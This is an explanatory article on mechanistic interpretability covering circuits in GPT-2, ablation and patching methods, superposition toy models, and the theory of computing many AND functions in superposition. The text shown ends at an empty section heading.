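# Superposition, redundancy and the search for small circuits in neural networks

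## What a circuit is, and four ways a computation can be spread out

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how the parts of a trained neural network turn its input into its output. Much of the work consists of looking for circuits, which are small sets of parts that carry out one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, every time it occurs. The idea goes back to 2020. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) proposed that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect those features, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Researchers have since described circuits in language models, but often a behaviour involves a great many parts, survives the removal of parts that looked essential, or runs through other parts when the sentence changes. Researchers do not yet know whether small circuits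 exist and current methods miss them, or whether the networks work some other way.

### The transformer as a running sum

Most of this research concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token position a vector, or list of numbers. Each layer adds its output to this vector, whereas a layer in a textbook neural network replaces the numbers it receives with new weighted sums. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called the running vector at each position the residual stream. Every part of the network reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, and writes to it by adding a result back.

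The parts that do this are attention heads and MLP blocks, and researchers call both components. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes how strongly the current position should draw on each earlier one (how strongly it "attends" to it) and adds a linear function of what it finds there. An MLP block works on one position at a time: it forms many weighted sums of the stream, passes each through a simple non-linear function, and adds a weighted combination of the results back. Each of those intermediate values is a neuron. GPT-2 small, the 2019 model that serves as the standard test case for circuit research, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads and one MLP block each, so 156 components in all. Leaving aside biases and a rescaling step, its last vector at any position is

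x_final = x_0 + (sum of all head outputs) + (sum of all MLP outputs),

where x_0 encodes the token and its position. A final matrix turns x_final into logits, one score for each possible next token. The higher the score, the more probable the token.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so whatever an attention head writes in layer 2 is still there at layer 9 unless something in between has cancelled it. A component in layer 9 can therefore read it directly. Elhage and colleagues measure this link by multiplying the output weights of the earlier layer by the input weights of the later one. They call the product "virtual weights" because it is not one of the network's actual weight matrices.

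We can then draw the network as a graph, with the components as nodes and an edge from one component to another if the second can receive the first one's output. This graph is large even for GPT-2 small. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which 1,158 edges are only 3.56% of the total. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for one behaviour, and researchers hope that it is very small.

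Components are units of the architecture, but not necessarily units of meaning. Researchers call a unit of meaning a feature, which is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of its activations (the numbers its parts produce on a given input). Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as the units of representation that do not break down into simpler independent factors, or alternatively as whatever a network would assign to single neurons if it had enough neurons. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by some thirty researchers, say that the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition. Some features, such as the days of the week, seem to lie on a circle rather than along a single line.

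The choice of nodes affects what counts as a circuit. The original programme used features as nodes. Most later work on language models used components instead, because researchers can list components in advance but have to find features first.

A circuit also belongs to a task, meaning a collection of similar inputs. The set of parts that a network relies on for one input is that input's support, which can differ from the task's circuit. Li and Subramani (2026) separate the two in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They score every part on one input and take the top-scoring few per cent as that input's circuit. They do this for 1,000 inputs, then define the task's circuit as the parts that appear in at least a chosen share of the individual circuits, such as half.

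### Removing parts and swapping them

Researchers test whether a part of the network matters by ablating it, or overwriting its output while the network runs, and seeing how this affects the answer. Ablation doesn't change the weights, and the experimenter has to choose the replacement output.

Zero ablation replaces a part's output with zeros. This is the simplest choice but a somewhat arbitrary one, because later parts may depend on the output's average value as a constant offset, and zero may be far from anything they normally receive. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the part's output on another input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs. If a head always outputs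 some name, mean ablation over sentences with different names removes the information about which name it is but keeps the information that it is a name.

Mean and resample ablation can still give different results. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts an average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many real activations. Suppose a later part of the network squares a value that is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. Mean ablation replaces the value with 0, which never occurs normally, so the square becomes 0. Resample ablation replaces it with +1 or −1, so the square stays 1.

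Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations on one input with those from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, overwrites one component's output with the saved value, and measures how far the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every component shows where the model processes the landmark, but not where it processes what the two sentences share. For example, a component that represents "the answer is a place" has nearly the same output in both runs, so patching it has almost no effect even if the model relies on it heavily.

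Patching can be done in two directions. Noising puts activations from a corrupted input into a clean run, which tests whether a part is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run, which tests whether the part is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda use two logic gates to show how much the results can differ. If component C needs both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising either one alone restores nothing. If either A or B is enough for C, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising either one alone does nothing because the other still works. In that case, an experimenter who knocks out one part at a time would conclude that neither matters.

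"Necessary" and "sufficient" have slightly different meanings for a whole circuit. A circuit is necessary if ablating it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when everything else is ablated. This standard of sufficiency is stricter than passing a denoising test. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head, which copies "Nobel" to the next position, and one neuron, which recognises the pair. Restoring only the neuron's clean output brings back "Prize", because that output already reflects what the head copied, but the neuron could not produce "Prize" without the head.

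### The circuit for indirect objects

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". An obvious way to do this is to collect the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one left over. On sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 in logits.

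Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, which changes a head's output only as chosen later parts of the network receive it. They took the replacement values from sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. They first found three heads that act directly on the logits, in the tenth and eleventh layers. These Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy her name into the prediction. They then found four S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject), which steer the Name Movers' attention away from "John". Tracing back further, they found two kinds of head at the second "John". Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John", and Induction Heads detect the repetition less directly, with the help of Previous Token Heads. Two other classes fit the recipe less well. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the right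 answer, and Backup Name Mover Heads take over the copying only when the ordinary Name Movers are removed.

The resulting circuit had 26 heads in seven classes. With all other heads mean-ablated, the model kept 87% of its lead for the right name. Each of the 26 also changed the lead by at least 1% of its original size under some combination of ablations. The recipe suggested misleading the model by adding a sentence that also repeats "Mary", which made it prefer the wrong name 23% of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit.

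The circuit did less well on their hardest test, which checked whether it contains everything the model uses. If it does, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should hurt both equally. This was roughly true for randomly chosen heads and for whole classes of heads, but when they deliberately searched for bad cases, they found sets of heads where the two differed by 3.09 logits, 87% of the original lead. The circuit's 26 heads amount to 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position, but this figure counts only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left every MLP block running, and the model cannot do the task if all the MLP blocks after the first are removed.

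Even so, the work understandably raised expectations. It described a model trained on ordinary text that used a single recipe for every sentence of the task, carried out by a couple of dozen heads with identifiable jobs. Other researchers soon automated the search for such subgraphs. According to Chen and colleagues, much of that later work inherited an unstated assumption that each function has one mechanism or nearly one, and built it into benchmarks that reward methods for recovering a known circuit or the smallest one. Another assumption is that the circuit is the same for every input. The 87% figure is an average over many sentences, so it can't show that this is true. Sharkey and colleagues cite later measurements in which performance varied widely between inputs, so a circuit could match the model well on average but badly on a given sentence.

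### Four meanings of "distributed"

When researchers can't find a clean circuit, they tend to say that the computation is distributed. "Distributed" can mean at least four different things, and removing one part of the network has a different effect in each case.

A feature may be spread across many neurons, each of which also serves other features. For example, four neurons can represent six features if each feature activates a different pair. Zeroing one neuron then halves the signal of three features and leaves the other three unharmed. The experimenter sees partial damage to several unrelated features and cannot tell what the neuron was for.

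Several parts may carry the same information. Suppose two attention heads each add 2 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and the network answers "Mary" whenever that difference is above zero. If one head's output is set to zero, the difference falls from 4 to 2 and the answer stays the same. The answer changes only when both heads are removed. Someone who tests one head at a time and counts correct answers would therefore miss its contribution, which is visible in the logits.

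Parts with different structures may be able to do the same job, which biologists call degeneracy. Suppose a network must detect whether a name has occurred before. One part compares the name with every earlier word, and another checks for a word marked as coming right after that name. If we remove either part, the other still detects the repetition. Unlike two copies, though, the parts fail under different conditions. For example, removing the component that adds the marks breaks only the second method. The Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads of the IOI circuit resemble this pair, but patching either group in GPT-2 small has a measurable effect, so neither fully compensates for the other.

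Finally, different inputs may rely on different parts. Suppose component A supplies the answer for sentences that begin with "When", component B supplies it for all others, and the two kinds of sentence are equally common. Ablating A cuts accuracy from 100% to 50%. A is indispensable for half the sentences and irrelevant to the rest, but the average makes it look moderately important to the whole task. Recording which sentences failed would show the difference.

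Real networks can mix all of these. A feature can be spread across many neurons in two places, and a spare mechanism may exist only for some inputs.

### Distributed without superposition

In superposition, one feature is spread across many neurons, and the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Olah (2023) argues in an informal note, *Distributed Representations*, that "distributed" and "superposed" mean different things, though people often treat them as synonyms. The note uses examples of coloured shapes that Thorpe devised in 1989 for a similar debate in neuroscience.

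Suppose a network has to represent objects that each have one of four colours and one of four shapes. It could use 16 neurons, one for each combination, which is not distributed at all. It could instead use eight neurons, one for each colour and one for each shape. A green square then activates two neurons, so the code is distributed, but each neuron still stands for one thing. Olah calls this composition. In the most extreme form of superposition, the network would number the 16 combinations in binary and use four neurons, each of which is on for half of the objects but has no single meaning that those objects share.

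Ablation separates these codes well. Removing the "green" neuron from the compositional code makes every green object lose its colour but keep its shape, which is easy to interpret. If one of the four binary neurons is removed instead, the 16 objects collapse into eight pairs that the network can no longer tell apart, and a reader would not have guessed which objects are paired.

Olah adds that composition and superposition compete for the same activation patterns. With m neurons that are each on or off, there are 2^m patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2^n patterns, so at most m features fit. If only one feature occurs at a time, up to 2^m fit, though reading them out takes a non-linear step. When features are sparse, meaning only a few are active on any input, networks can fall between these extremes, because most combinations never occur and their patterns are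 free for other uses. In Thorpe's intermediate code, for example, one pair of neurons active together means green and another pair means square, so colours share neurons with other colours and shapes with other shapes.

A large number of active neurons is weak evidence of superposition, since composition produces it too. A neuron that responds to unrelated things (a polysemantic neuron) is better evidence but still ambiguous. Bereska and Gavves list three proposed causes of polysemantic neurons, one of which is superposition. Another is redundancy that arises from noise during training, such as the random switching-off of neurons, which encourages a network to spread each feature over several neurons. The simplest is that a network has no more features than neurons, and the features lie at right angles to one another but along directions that do not line up with the neurons. Rotating the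 axes would then recover every feature exactly.

There are four proposed explanations for why small circuits have been so hard to find. The first is superposition. Circuits may be small when drawn between features and look large only because researchers draw them between neurons and heads. The second is redundancy. If a network has several copies of a part, or different parts that do the same job, a small set of parts may be sufficient without being necessary. Third, circuits may depend on the input, so that each sentence uses few parts but the next sentence uses others. Fourth, some researchers think that small circuits do exist in ordinary neurons, and that earlier search methods made them look bigger than they are. These explanations are compatible in principle, and different ones could apply to the same network on different tasks.

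## Superposition: why one feature is spread over many neurons

A language model can make use of a feature for every person, place and phrase in its training text, and there are far more of these than there are neurons in any layer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that models know about people of very modest fame, probably more of them than they have neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks fit the extra features in by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. If the features of an input have values x_1 to x_n, the activations of a layer are

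h = x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + … + x_nW_n,

where W_i is the direction of feature i, a list of m numbers, and m is smaller than n. Each neuron is one entry of h, and a direction usually has many non-zero entries, so features share neurons.

The next layer can read feature i by taking the dot product of h with W_i. The result is x_i times the squared length of W_i, plus x_j(W_j·W_i) for every other active feature j. These extra terms are called interference, and they would all be zero if the directions were exactly at right angles. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks", in which every feature would have its own neuron.

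Parts of this idea are much older. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed that a neural network could store a symbolic structure as a sum of vectors, one for each symbol in its role. In the 2000s, mathematicians working on compressed sensing showed how to recover a long list of numbers from far fewer measurements if most of the numbers are zero. Arora and colleagues found a similar structure in word vectors, which are lists of numbers learned from the words that appear around each word. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), they argued that the vector for a word like "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses. They built each word's vector from five out of 2,000 basic vectors. *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017) reported that the result captured English word senses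 about as well as a competent non-native speaker. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues then described the problem in a vision model, where a neuron that detected cars was connected to neurons that seemed to detect dogs.

### How many directions fit

A space of m dimensions can hold only m directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can hold a huge number that are nearly at right angles. Suppose we choose each direction by tossing a coin for every dimension, writing +1/√m for heads and −1/√m for tails. The dot product of two such vectors is the average of m random signs, which is typically about 1/√m in size, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions.

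A standard bound says that the dot product exceeds ε in size with probability at most 2exp(−mε²/2). N directions form about N²/2 pairs, so we should expect fewer than N²exp(−mε²/2) pairs to overlap by more than ε. If this number is below one, some set of N directions has no such pair. We can therefore always find about

N = exp(mε²/4)

directions that overlap by no more than ε. For m = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, this is e^25, or about 72 billion. Doubling the number of dimensions squares it.

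A network cannot use all these directions, because interference adds up. If k features are active and each contributes a random error of about 1/√m, the total error is about √(k/m). In 10,000 dimensions, 100 active features give an error of 0.1, and 2,500 give an error of 0.5.

Elhage and colleagues use compressed sensing to estimate the maximum number of features that m dimensions can represent. Recovering n values, of which at most k are non-zero, requires a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k). If each feature is active on a fixed share p of inputs, k is about pn, so the number of features per dimension is at most proportional to 1/(p log(1/p)). This is about 22 for p = 1% and 145 for p = 0.1%, times a constant that the theory does not specify. For a given p, the number of usable features therefore grows only in proportion to m, but it is much larger when features are rare.

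### The toy model

These arguments show that superposition is possible, but not that training produces it. To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data whose features they knew. Each input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. S is called the sparsity, and 1 − S the density. The network squeezes the n values into m dimensions and then tries to restore them:

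h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions W_i, b is a list of constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance I_i:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i(x_i − x′_i)²

Importance stands for how much a feature would help a real network with its task.

In one experiment the network had 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. Without the ReLU, it always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same on dense data but represented more features as the data became sparser. At first it put some of the less important features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and eventually all the features shared dimensions.

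The reason is easiest to see from the loss of the version without a ReLU, which behaves roughly like

Σ_i I_i(1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j(W_i·W_j)².

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. In a linear network that already represents as many features as it has dimensions, the error from overlap always outweighs the benefit of adding another feature. A ReLU removes some of this error. If only feature i is active and W_j points partly opposite to W_i, output j is negative and the ReLU turns it into zero, which is correct. Small positive overlaps still cause errors, but a negative bias can cancel them. Sparsity helps because it makes inputs with several active features rare.

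### Ignoring a feature, giving it a dimension, or sharing

A network with two features and a single dimension has three natural solutions. It can ignore the second feature (W = [1, 0]), ignore the first (W = [0, 1]), or store both in opposite directions (W = [1, −1]).

We can compare these by hand if we leave the bias at zero. Let p be the density, and let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance r. Ignoring the second feature gives an average loss of rp/3, since the mean square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3. Ignoring the first gives p/3. The opposite pair makes errors only when both features are active, which happens on a fraction p² of inputs. Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose mean square is 1/6, so the average loss is p²(1 + r)/6. This is lower than the loss from ignoring the second feature when p < 2r/(1 + r), and lower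 than the loss from ignoring the first when p < 2/(1 + r).

For example, suppose the second feature is a tenth as important as the first. The optimal network uses the dimension for only the first feature at densities above about 18%, and for both features at lower densities. If the second feature is instead ten times as important as the first, the optimal network uses the dimension for only the second feature above about 18%, and for both below that.

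Elhage and colleagues call this abrupt switch a phase change. They trained ten networks at each of many combinations of density and importance and found the same three regions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, who replicated the experiment and solved this case exactly, found that some of the transitions are smooth rather than abrupt, and that when both features are common and important, the best solution can point them in the same direction.

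### Five features in two dimensions

With five equally important features, two dimensions and a density of 5%, the trained directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a dot product of 0.309. Directions that are not neighbours are 144° apart and have a dot product of −0.809. Suppose that each direction has length 1 and each bias is −0.309, just enough to cancel the overlap between neighbours. Numbering the features around the pentagon and giving each active feature a value of 1, we get:

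| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, its output is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. Its two neighbours get 0.309 − 0.309 = 0, and the other two features come out negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero. Only the correct feature has a nonzero output, though it is a little weaker than the input. Trained networks make up for this by using slightly longer vectors.

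The code fails when features 1 and 3 are both active. Each gets 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which becomes zero, so the output misses both. Feature 2, which is inactive and lies between them, gets 0.309 from each and loses 0.309 to the bias, so the network wrongly outputs 0.309 for it.

The failure in the last row is rare when features are sparse. At a density of 5%, about 77% of inputs have no active feature and 20% have exactly one. Only 2.1% have exactly two, and half of the possible pairs are neighbours, so the failure affects about 1% of inputs. A network that kept two features and ignored the other three would make an error every time one of those three occurred. At a density of 50%, 31% of inputs have two active features and 50% have more than two, so the pentagon would be a very bad code.

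### From directions to neurons

In this toy model we can rotate h without changing the model's behaviour, as long as we rotate the weights to match. The individual entries of h therefore have no special status, and the same is true of the residual stream. But in an MLP block, the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which favours aligning features with neurons during training.

Elhage and colleagues imitated this by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer of a network with ten features and five neurons. When features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As features became rarer, some neurons still represented one feature while others represented several. At densities of 4% and below, each feature corresponded to a different pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so each neuron served four features. These results come from the best of 1,000 networks trained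 at each setting, because small networks often got stuck on worse solutions. The researchers also found that such networks can store superposed features and compute simple functions of them.

### When features occur together

Most of these experiments use independent features, which is unrealistic for text. For example, someone who mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas. In the pentagon, two neighbouring features that are active together both come out exactly right, which suggests that such correlations could help.

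Elhage and colleagues tested features that always occur together. Training put them at right angles if there was room and side by side if there wasn't. With even less room, it merged them into one direction. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions. But these were small, made-up groups of features, and researchers still usually treated interference in superposition as noise for the network to minimise and filter out.

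Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that this account is incomplete. They trained the same kind of network to compress records of which common words, out of 10,000, appear in a passage of Wikipedia. The features are known, as in the toy model, but their correlations come from real text.

Interference can help when features occur together. Suppose two words always appear together, and the network gives both the same direction with length 1/√2. Each word contributes 1/2 to its own output, and interference from the other word supplies the missing 1/2. Both outputs are then exactly 1, in a single dimension and without a ReLU. More generally, if the values of many features vary along only m independent directions, m dimensions can restore all of them without filtering. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition. It also needs smaller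 weights, because the squared lengths of the feature directions add up to m, whereas filtering out interference requires a length of about 1 for every feature. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours linear superposition.

In the trained network, the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. A decoder without a ReLU recovered 98% of their variance. "Christmas" lay near "December", so a mention of December helped the network restore "Christmas". If a passage mentioned every month, the months' contributions to "Christmas" almost cancelled out.

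The two mechanisms also work together. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructed it. The surrounding words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained it. The ReLU and a negative bias prevented most false alarms in similar passages without the word. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a non-linear one.

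We should therefore not expect the directions of related features to be nearly orthogonal, or treat every overlap between them as an error. How well a feature can be read may also depend on which other features are active, so testing it in isolation can be misleading. Filtering still matters for largely unrelated features. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are much simpler than language models and that they have no complete theory of when each mechanism dominates.

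### Evidence from language models

Nobody can list the features of a real language model in advance, so the evidence for superposition there is indirect. Some evidence from real networks fits the toy model well. In InceptionV1, a vision model, polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers, where features are more specific and so presumably rarer. Elhage and colleagues also report that neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic. They suggest that this layer distinguishes the meanings of tokens such as "die", which is a different word in English and German, and that features for these meanings would be very sparse. They are less confident that the pentagons and other neat shapes occur outside toy models.

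More evidence comes from dictionary learning, which approximates a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, using sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million directions. Many of the directions they examined had a clear meaning, such as one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images. Strengthening such directions changed the model's output in ways that fitted their meanings, which is evidence that the model uses them.

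But this success does not prove the hypothesis. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary and train it to use few directions at a time, so it can contain more directions than the model has dimensions, regardless of what the model represents. Templeton and colleagues took superposition as their starting point. About 65% of the directions in their largest dictionary never activated on a sample of ten million tokens, and they say they lack a rigorous way to check whether the rest capture what the model computes.

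*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) tests a different prediction. If two networks superpose the same features in different ways, their raw activations should look less alike than the features do. For random codes, the paper calculates that one common similarity score drops to about m/n, even when both networks represent exactly the same features. In pretrained vision and language models, comparing the outputs of sparse autoencoders gave higher similarity than comparing raw activations. Rotating the axes would not lower these scores, so this result is more informative than the existence of polysemantic neurons. However, two networks could also score lower because they scale the same features differently. The paper describes its results as consistent with superposition, which seems right.

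### Features with more than one dimension

The original hypothesis gives each feature a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features need more than one. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that never occur together. The latitude and longitude of a place would count as two features if they varied independently. A position on a circle can't be split like this, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other down to two values.

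Engels et al. (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on circles. By intervening on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they gathered evidence that these models use them for arithmetic with days and months. They therefore restate the superposition hypothesis to say that activations are sums of many sparse, low-dimensional features, which occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces instead of single lines.

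This also complicates the evidence from dictionaries. Engels and colleagues argue that a sparse autoencoder is likely to cover one circle with many similar directions, because it then needs fewer directions at a time to represent each point. A dictionary can therefore contain many more directions than the model has features.

A circle of months could also be twelve correlated one-dimensional features, as in the word-list network. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the geometry matches how often the items occur together. They trained a network to give the relative positions of American cities, using data in which every pair of cities occurred together equally often. The network still arranged the cities like a map. With only the part of the embeddings that encoded the coordinates, its accuracy was 93%. Removing that part reduced accuracy to 22%. Correlations cannot explain this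 map, so the network must have learned the coordinates because the task required them. In a language model, both causes may contribute, and they are harder to tell apart.

### Other reasons why neurons look polysemantic

Polysemantic neurons are common. A forum post, *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain the 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model. GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of them. The post also lists several ways neurons could be polysemantic without superposition.

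One is that the computation itself may mix features. To multiply two numbers x and y, a network can use the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

and approximate the two squares with ReLU neurons. Some neurons then respond when either x or y is large. A researcher who expected a neuron for x and another for y would call them polysemantic, although there are only two features and they fit easily into two dimensions. Training may also stop at a solution that works well but mixes features for no good reason. If the features are sparse, they rarely clash, so there is little pressure to separate them. Finally, a neuron may represent a combination of correlated features, or the network may encode information in some non-linear way that doesn't involve feature directions at all.

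The post gives no confirmed example from a real language model and accepts that superposition probably causes much of the polysemanticity we see. It also criticises the toy model for penalising even tiny positive interference, which real networks may learn to ignore. Other researchers think neurons are less polysemantic than they appear.

### What superposition does to a circuit

Suppose that feature A in one layer activates feature B in the next, and that each is spread over 50 neurons. This circuit has a single edge when described in terms of features, but 50 × 50 = 2,500 edges when described in terms of neurons, and all 100 neurons also help represent other features. The individual weights are also hard to interpret. *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of two neurons that each encode five features, so the one weight between them governs 25 connections between features.

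Ablation on a single task can hide this problem. Most of a neuron's other features are inactive on sentences about Mary and John, so removing the neuron seems to damage only the model's ability to name the indirect object. The same ablation might disrupt the model's handling of chemistry or French. A narrow task can also make superposition hard to see, because the directions of features that occur together are sometimes at right angles even when the layer represents more features than it has neurons. If the hypothesis is right, a circuit made of neurons will include many that also serve unrelated tasks.

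## Computation in superposition: how many small circuits could share the same components

A network could store its features in superposition and still have small circuits made of neurons. Suppose the residual stream holds a million overlapping features, and each neuron in the next MLP block reads two of them, computes one useful function and writes the result back. The features would be hard to find, but each function would have its own neuron, so removing a neuron would disable only one function.

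A network with fewer neurons than functions to compute can't give each function its own neuron, so functions have to share. A layer performs computation in superposition when it computes more non-linear functions than it has neurons, which is possible because few of the functions matter on any one input. The toy models in the previous section mostly reconstructed their inputs, so they show little about how many functions a layer can compute this way.

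### Computing every AND

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied a task they call universal-AND. The input is a list of n features, each 0 or 1, of which at most k are 1. The network has to compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. The obvious way is to use one neuron per pair, since

ReLU(x_i + x_j − 1)

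is exactly this AND. But n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons.

Their construction uses far fewer neurons. Each weight from a feature to a neuron is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. Every neuron has a bias of −1, so its output is one less than the number of active features connected to it, or zero if there are none. The output is therefore above zero only when at least two connected features are active. To read off the AND of x_i and x_j, we average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

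For example, take 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons and q = 10%. Each pair of features shares about 100 neurons, and any third feature connects to about ten of these. If exactly three features are active, the average readings are:

| Active features in the pair | Correct answer | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.10 |
| One | 0 | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.03 |

When both features are active, every shared neuron outputs at least 1, and the third active feature adds another 1 in a tenth of them. When only one of the two is active, that feature cancels the bias of −1 in every shared neuron, so each of the other two active features adds 1 wherever it connects. When neither is active, a shared neuron responds only if it connects to at least two of the three active features. A threshold of one half gives the right answer in all three cases.

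The averaging is essential because any single shared neuron responds wrongly with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19% when one feature of the pair and two others are active. The average over 100 neurons is much steadier and typically stays within about 0.04 of 0.2. But averaging also makes each AND depend on about 100 neurons, and each neuron contributes to about 5,000 ANDs. Zeroing one neuron therefore lowers about 5,000 readings by only about 1% each.

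For the general proof, Hänni and colleagues set q = (log n)²/√m, where m is the number of neurons. (This formula is meant for much larger networks and would make q nearly 50% in the example.) Each pair then shares about (log n)⁴ neurons at any layer width, while a third feature connects to a smaller fraction of them as the layer widens. The error shrinks roughly as 1/√m, so keeping it below ε takes about 1/ε² neurons, times a power of log n.

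This count assumes that the input features are not in superposition. If they are, each neuron also picks up their interference. For this case, the paper's abstract gives n^(2/3) neurons, ignoring powers of log n. Its theorem for a single layer gives √n/ε², and its theorem for deep circuits gives n^(2/3)k². All three are far below the number of pairs.

Deep circuits need more neurons because errors can grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert error-correction layers. Such a layer reads each feature, writes it to a random set of neurons, and rounds each neuron's value to the nearest whole number, which removes errors smaller than 1/3. This works for up to about m^1.5 features. A circuit with L layers then occupies 2L layers of the network, so the circuit's layers need not match the network's.

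Hänni and colleagues also proved that, for any pair of features, some weighted sum of the neurons in a wide enough layer with random weights gives their AND. A researcher could therefore find a direction for "A and B" in a model's activations even if the model never uses it. They suggest that some of the directions sparse autoencoders find may also be unused.

### The limit of compression

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, looked for the smallest network that could compute many ANDs of its input features. Suppose a network has to compute F particular ANDs in a given order, each combining two of n features. There are about (n²/2)^F ways to choose them, and each choice needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least about F log₂(n²/2) bits. For 1,000 ANDs and 1,000 features, this is about 18,900 bits, or about 2,400 weights at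 8 bits each. A network with a single square weight matrix would therefore need at least 49 neurons.

In general, the number of weights must grow at least as fast as F log F, and the number of neurons at least as fast as √(F log F). The bound on weights applies to any kind of neuron or architecture, and Adler and Shavit show that it still holds if the network is allowed some errors. They also describe a network that comes close to the limit. If only a fixed number of features are active at once, it needs about √F log F neurons and makes no errors. When each input feature affects only a few outputs, the network sends the inputs for each AND to a small set of neurons, its channel, which overlaps with the channels of other ANDs. According to Adler and Shavit, later work found this technique in small trained networks.

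Conversely, m neurons can compute at most about m²/log m functions. For 10,000 neurons, this is about 11 million, times an unspecified constant. As shown in the previous section, 10,000 dimensions have room for 72 billion nearly orthogonal directions, so a network can store far more features than it can compute.

Universal-AND does not break this bound, even though its neuron count grows much more slowly than the number of pairs. It is one fixed function, and the neuron count leaves out the weights that read off individual pairs. In the example above, reading off every pair takes about 50 million weights. The construction reduces the number of neurons needed, but not the number of weights. A network that needs only certain pairs still has to store which ones.

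The same bound limits how far engineers can shrink a model by deleting weights, storing them with fewer bits, or training a smaller model to imitate it. A model that is too small cannot hold the information needed to specify all the functions. However, the bound applies to arbitrary collections of functions. If the functions follow a pattern, a shorter description may be enough.

### Small networks inside a large one

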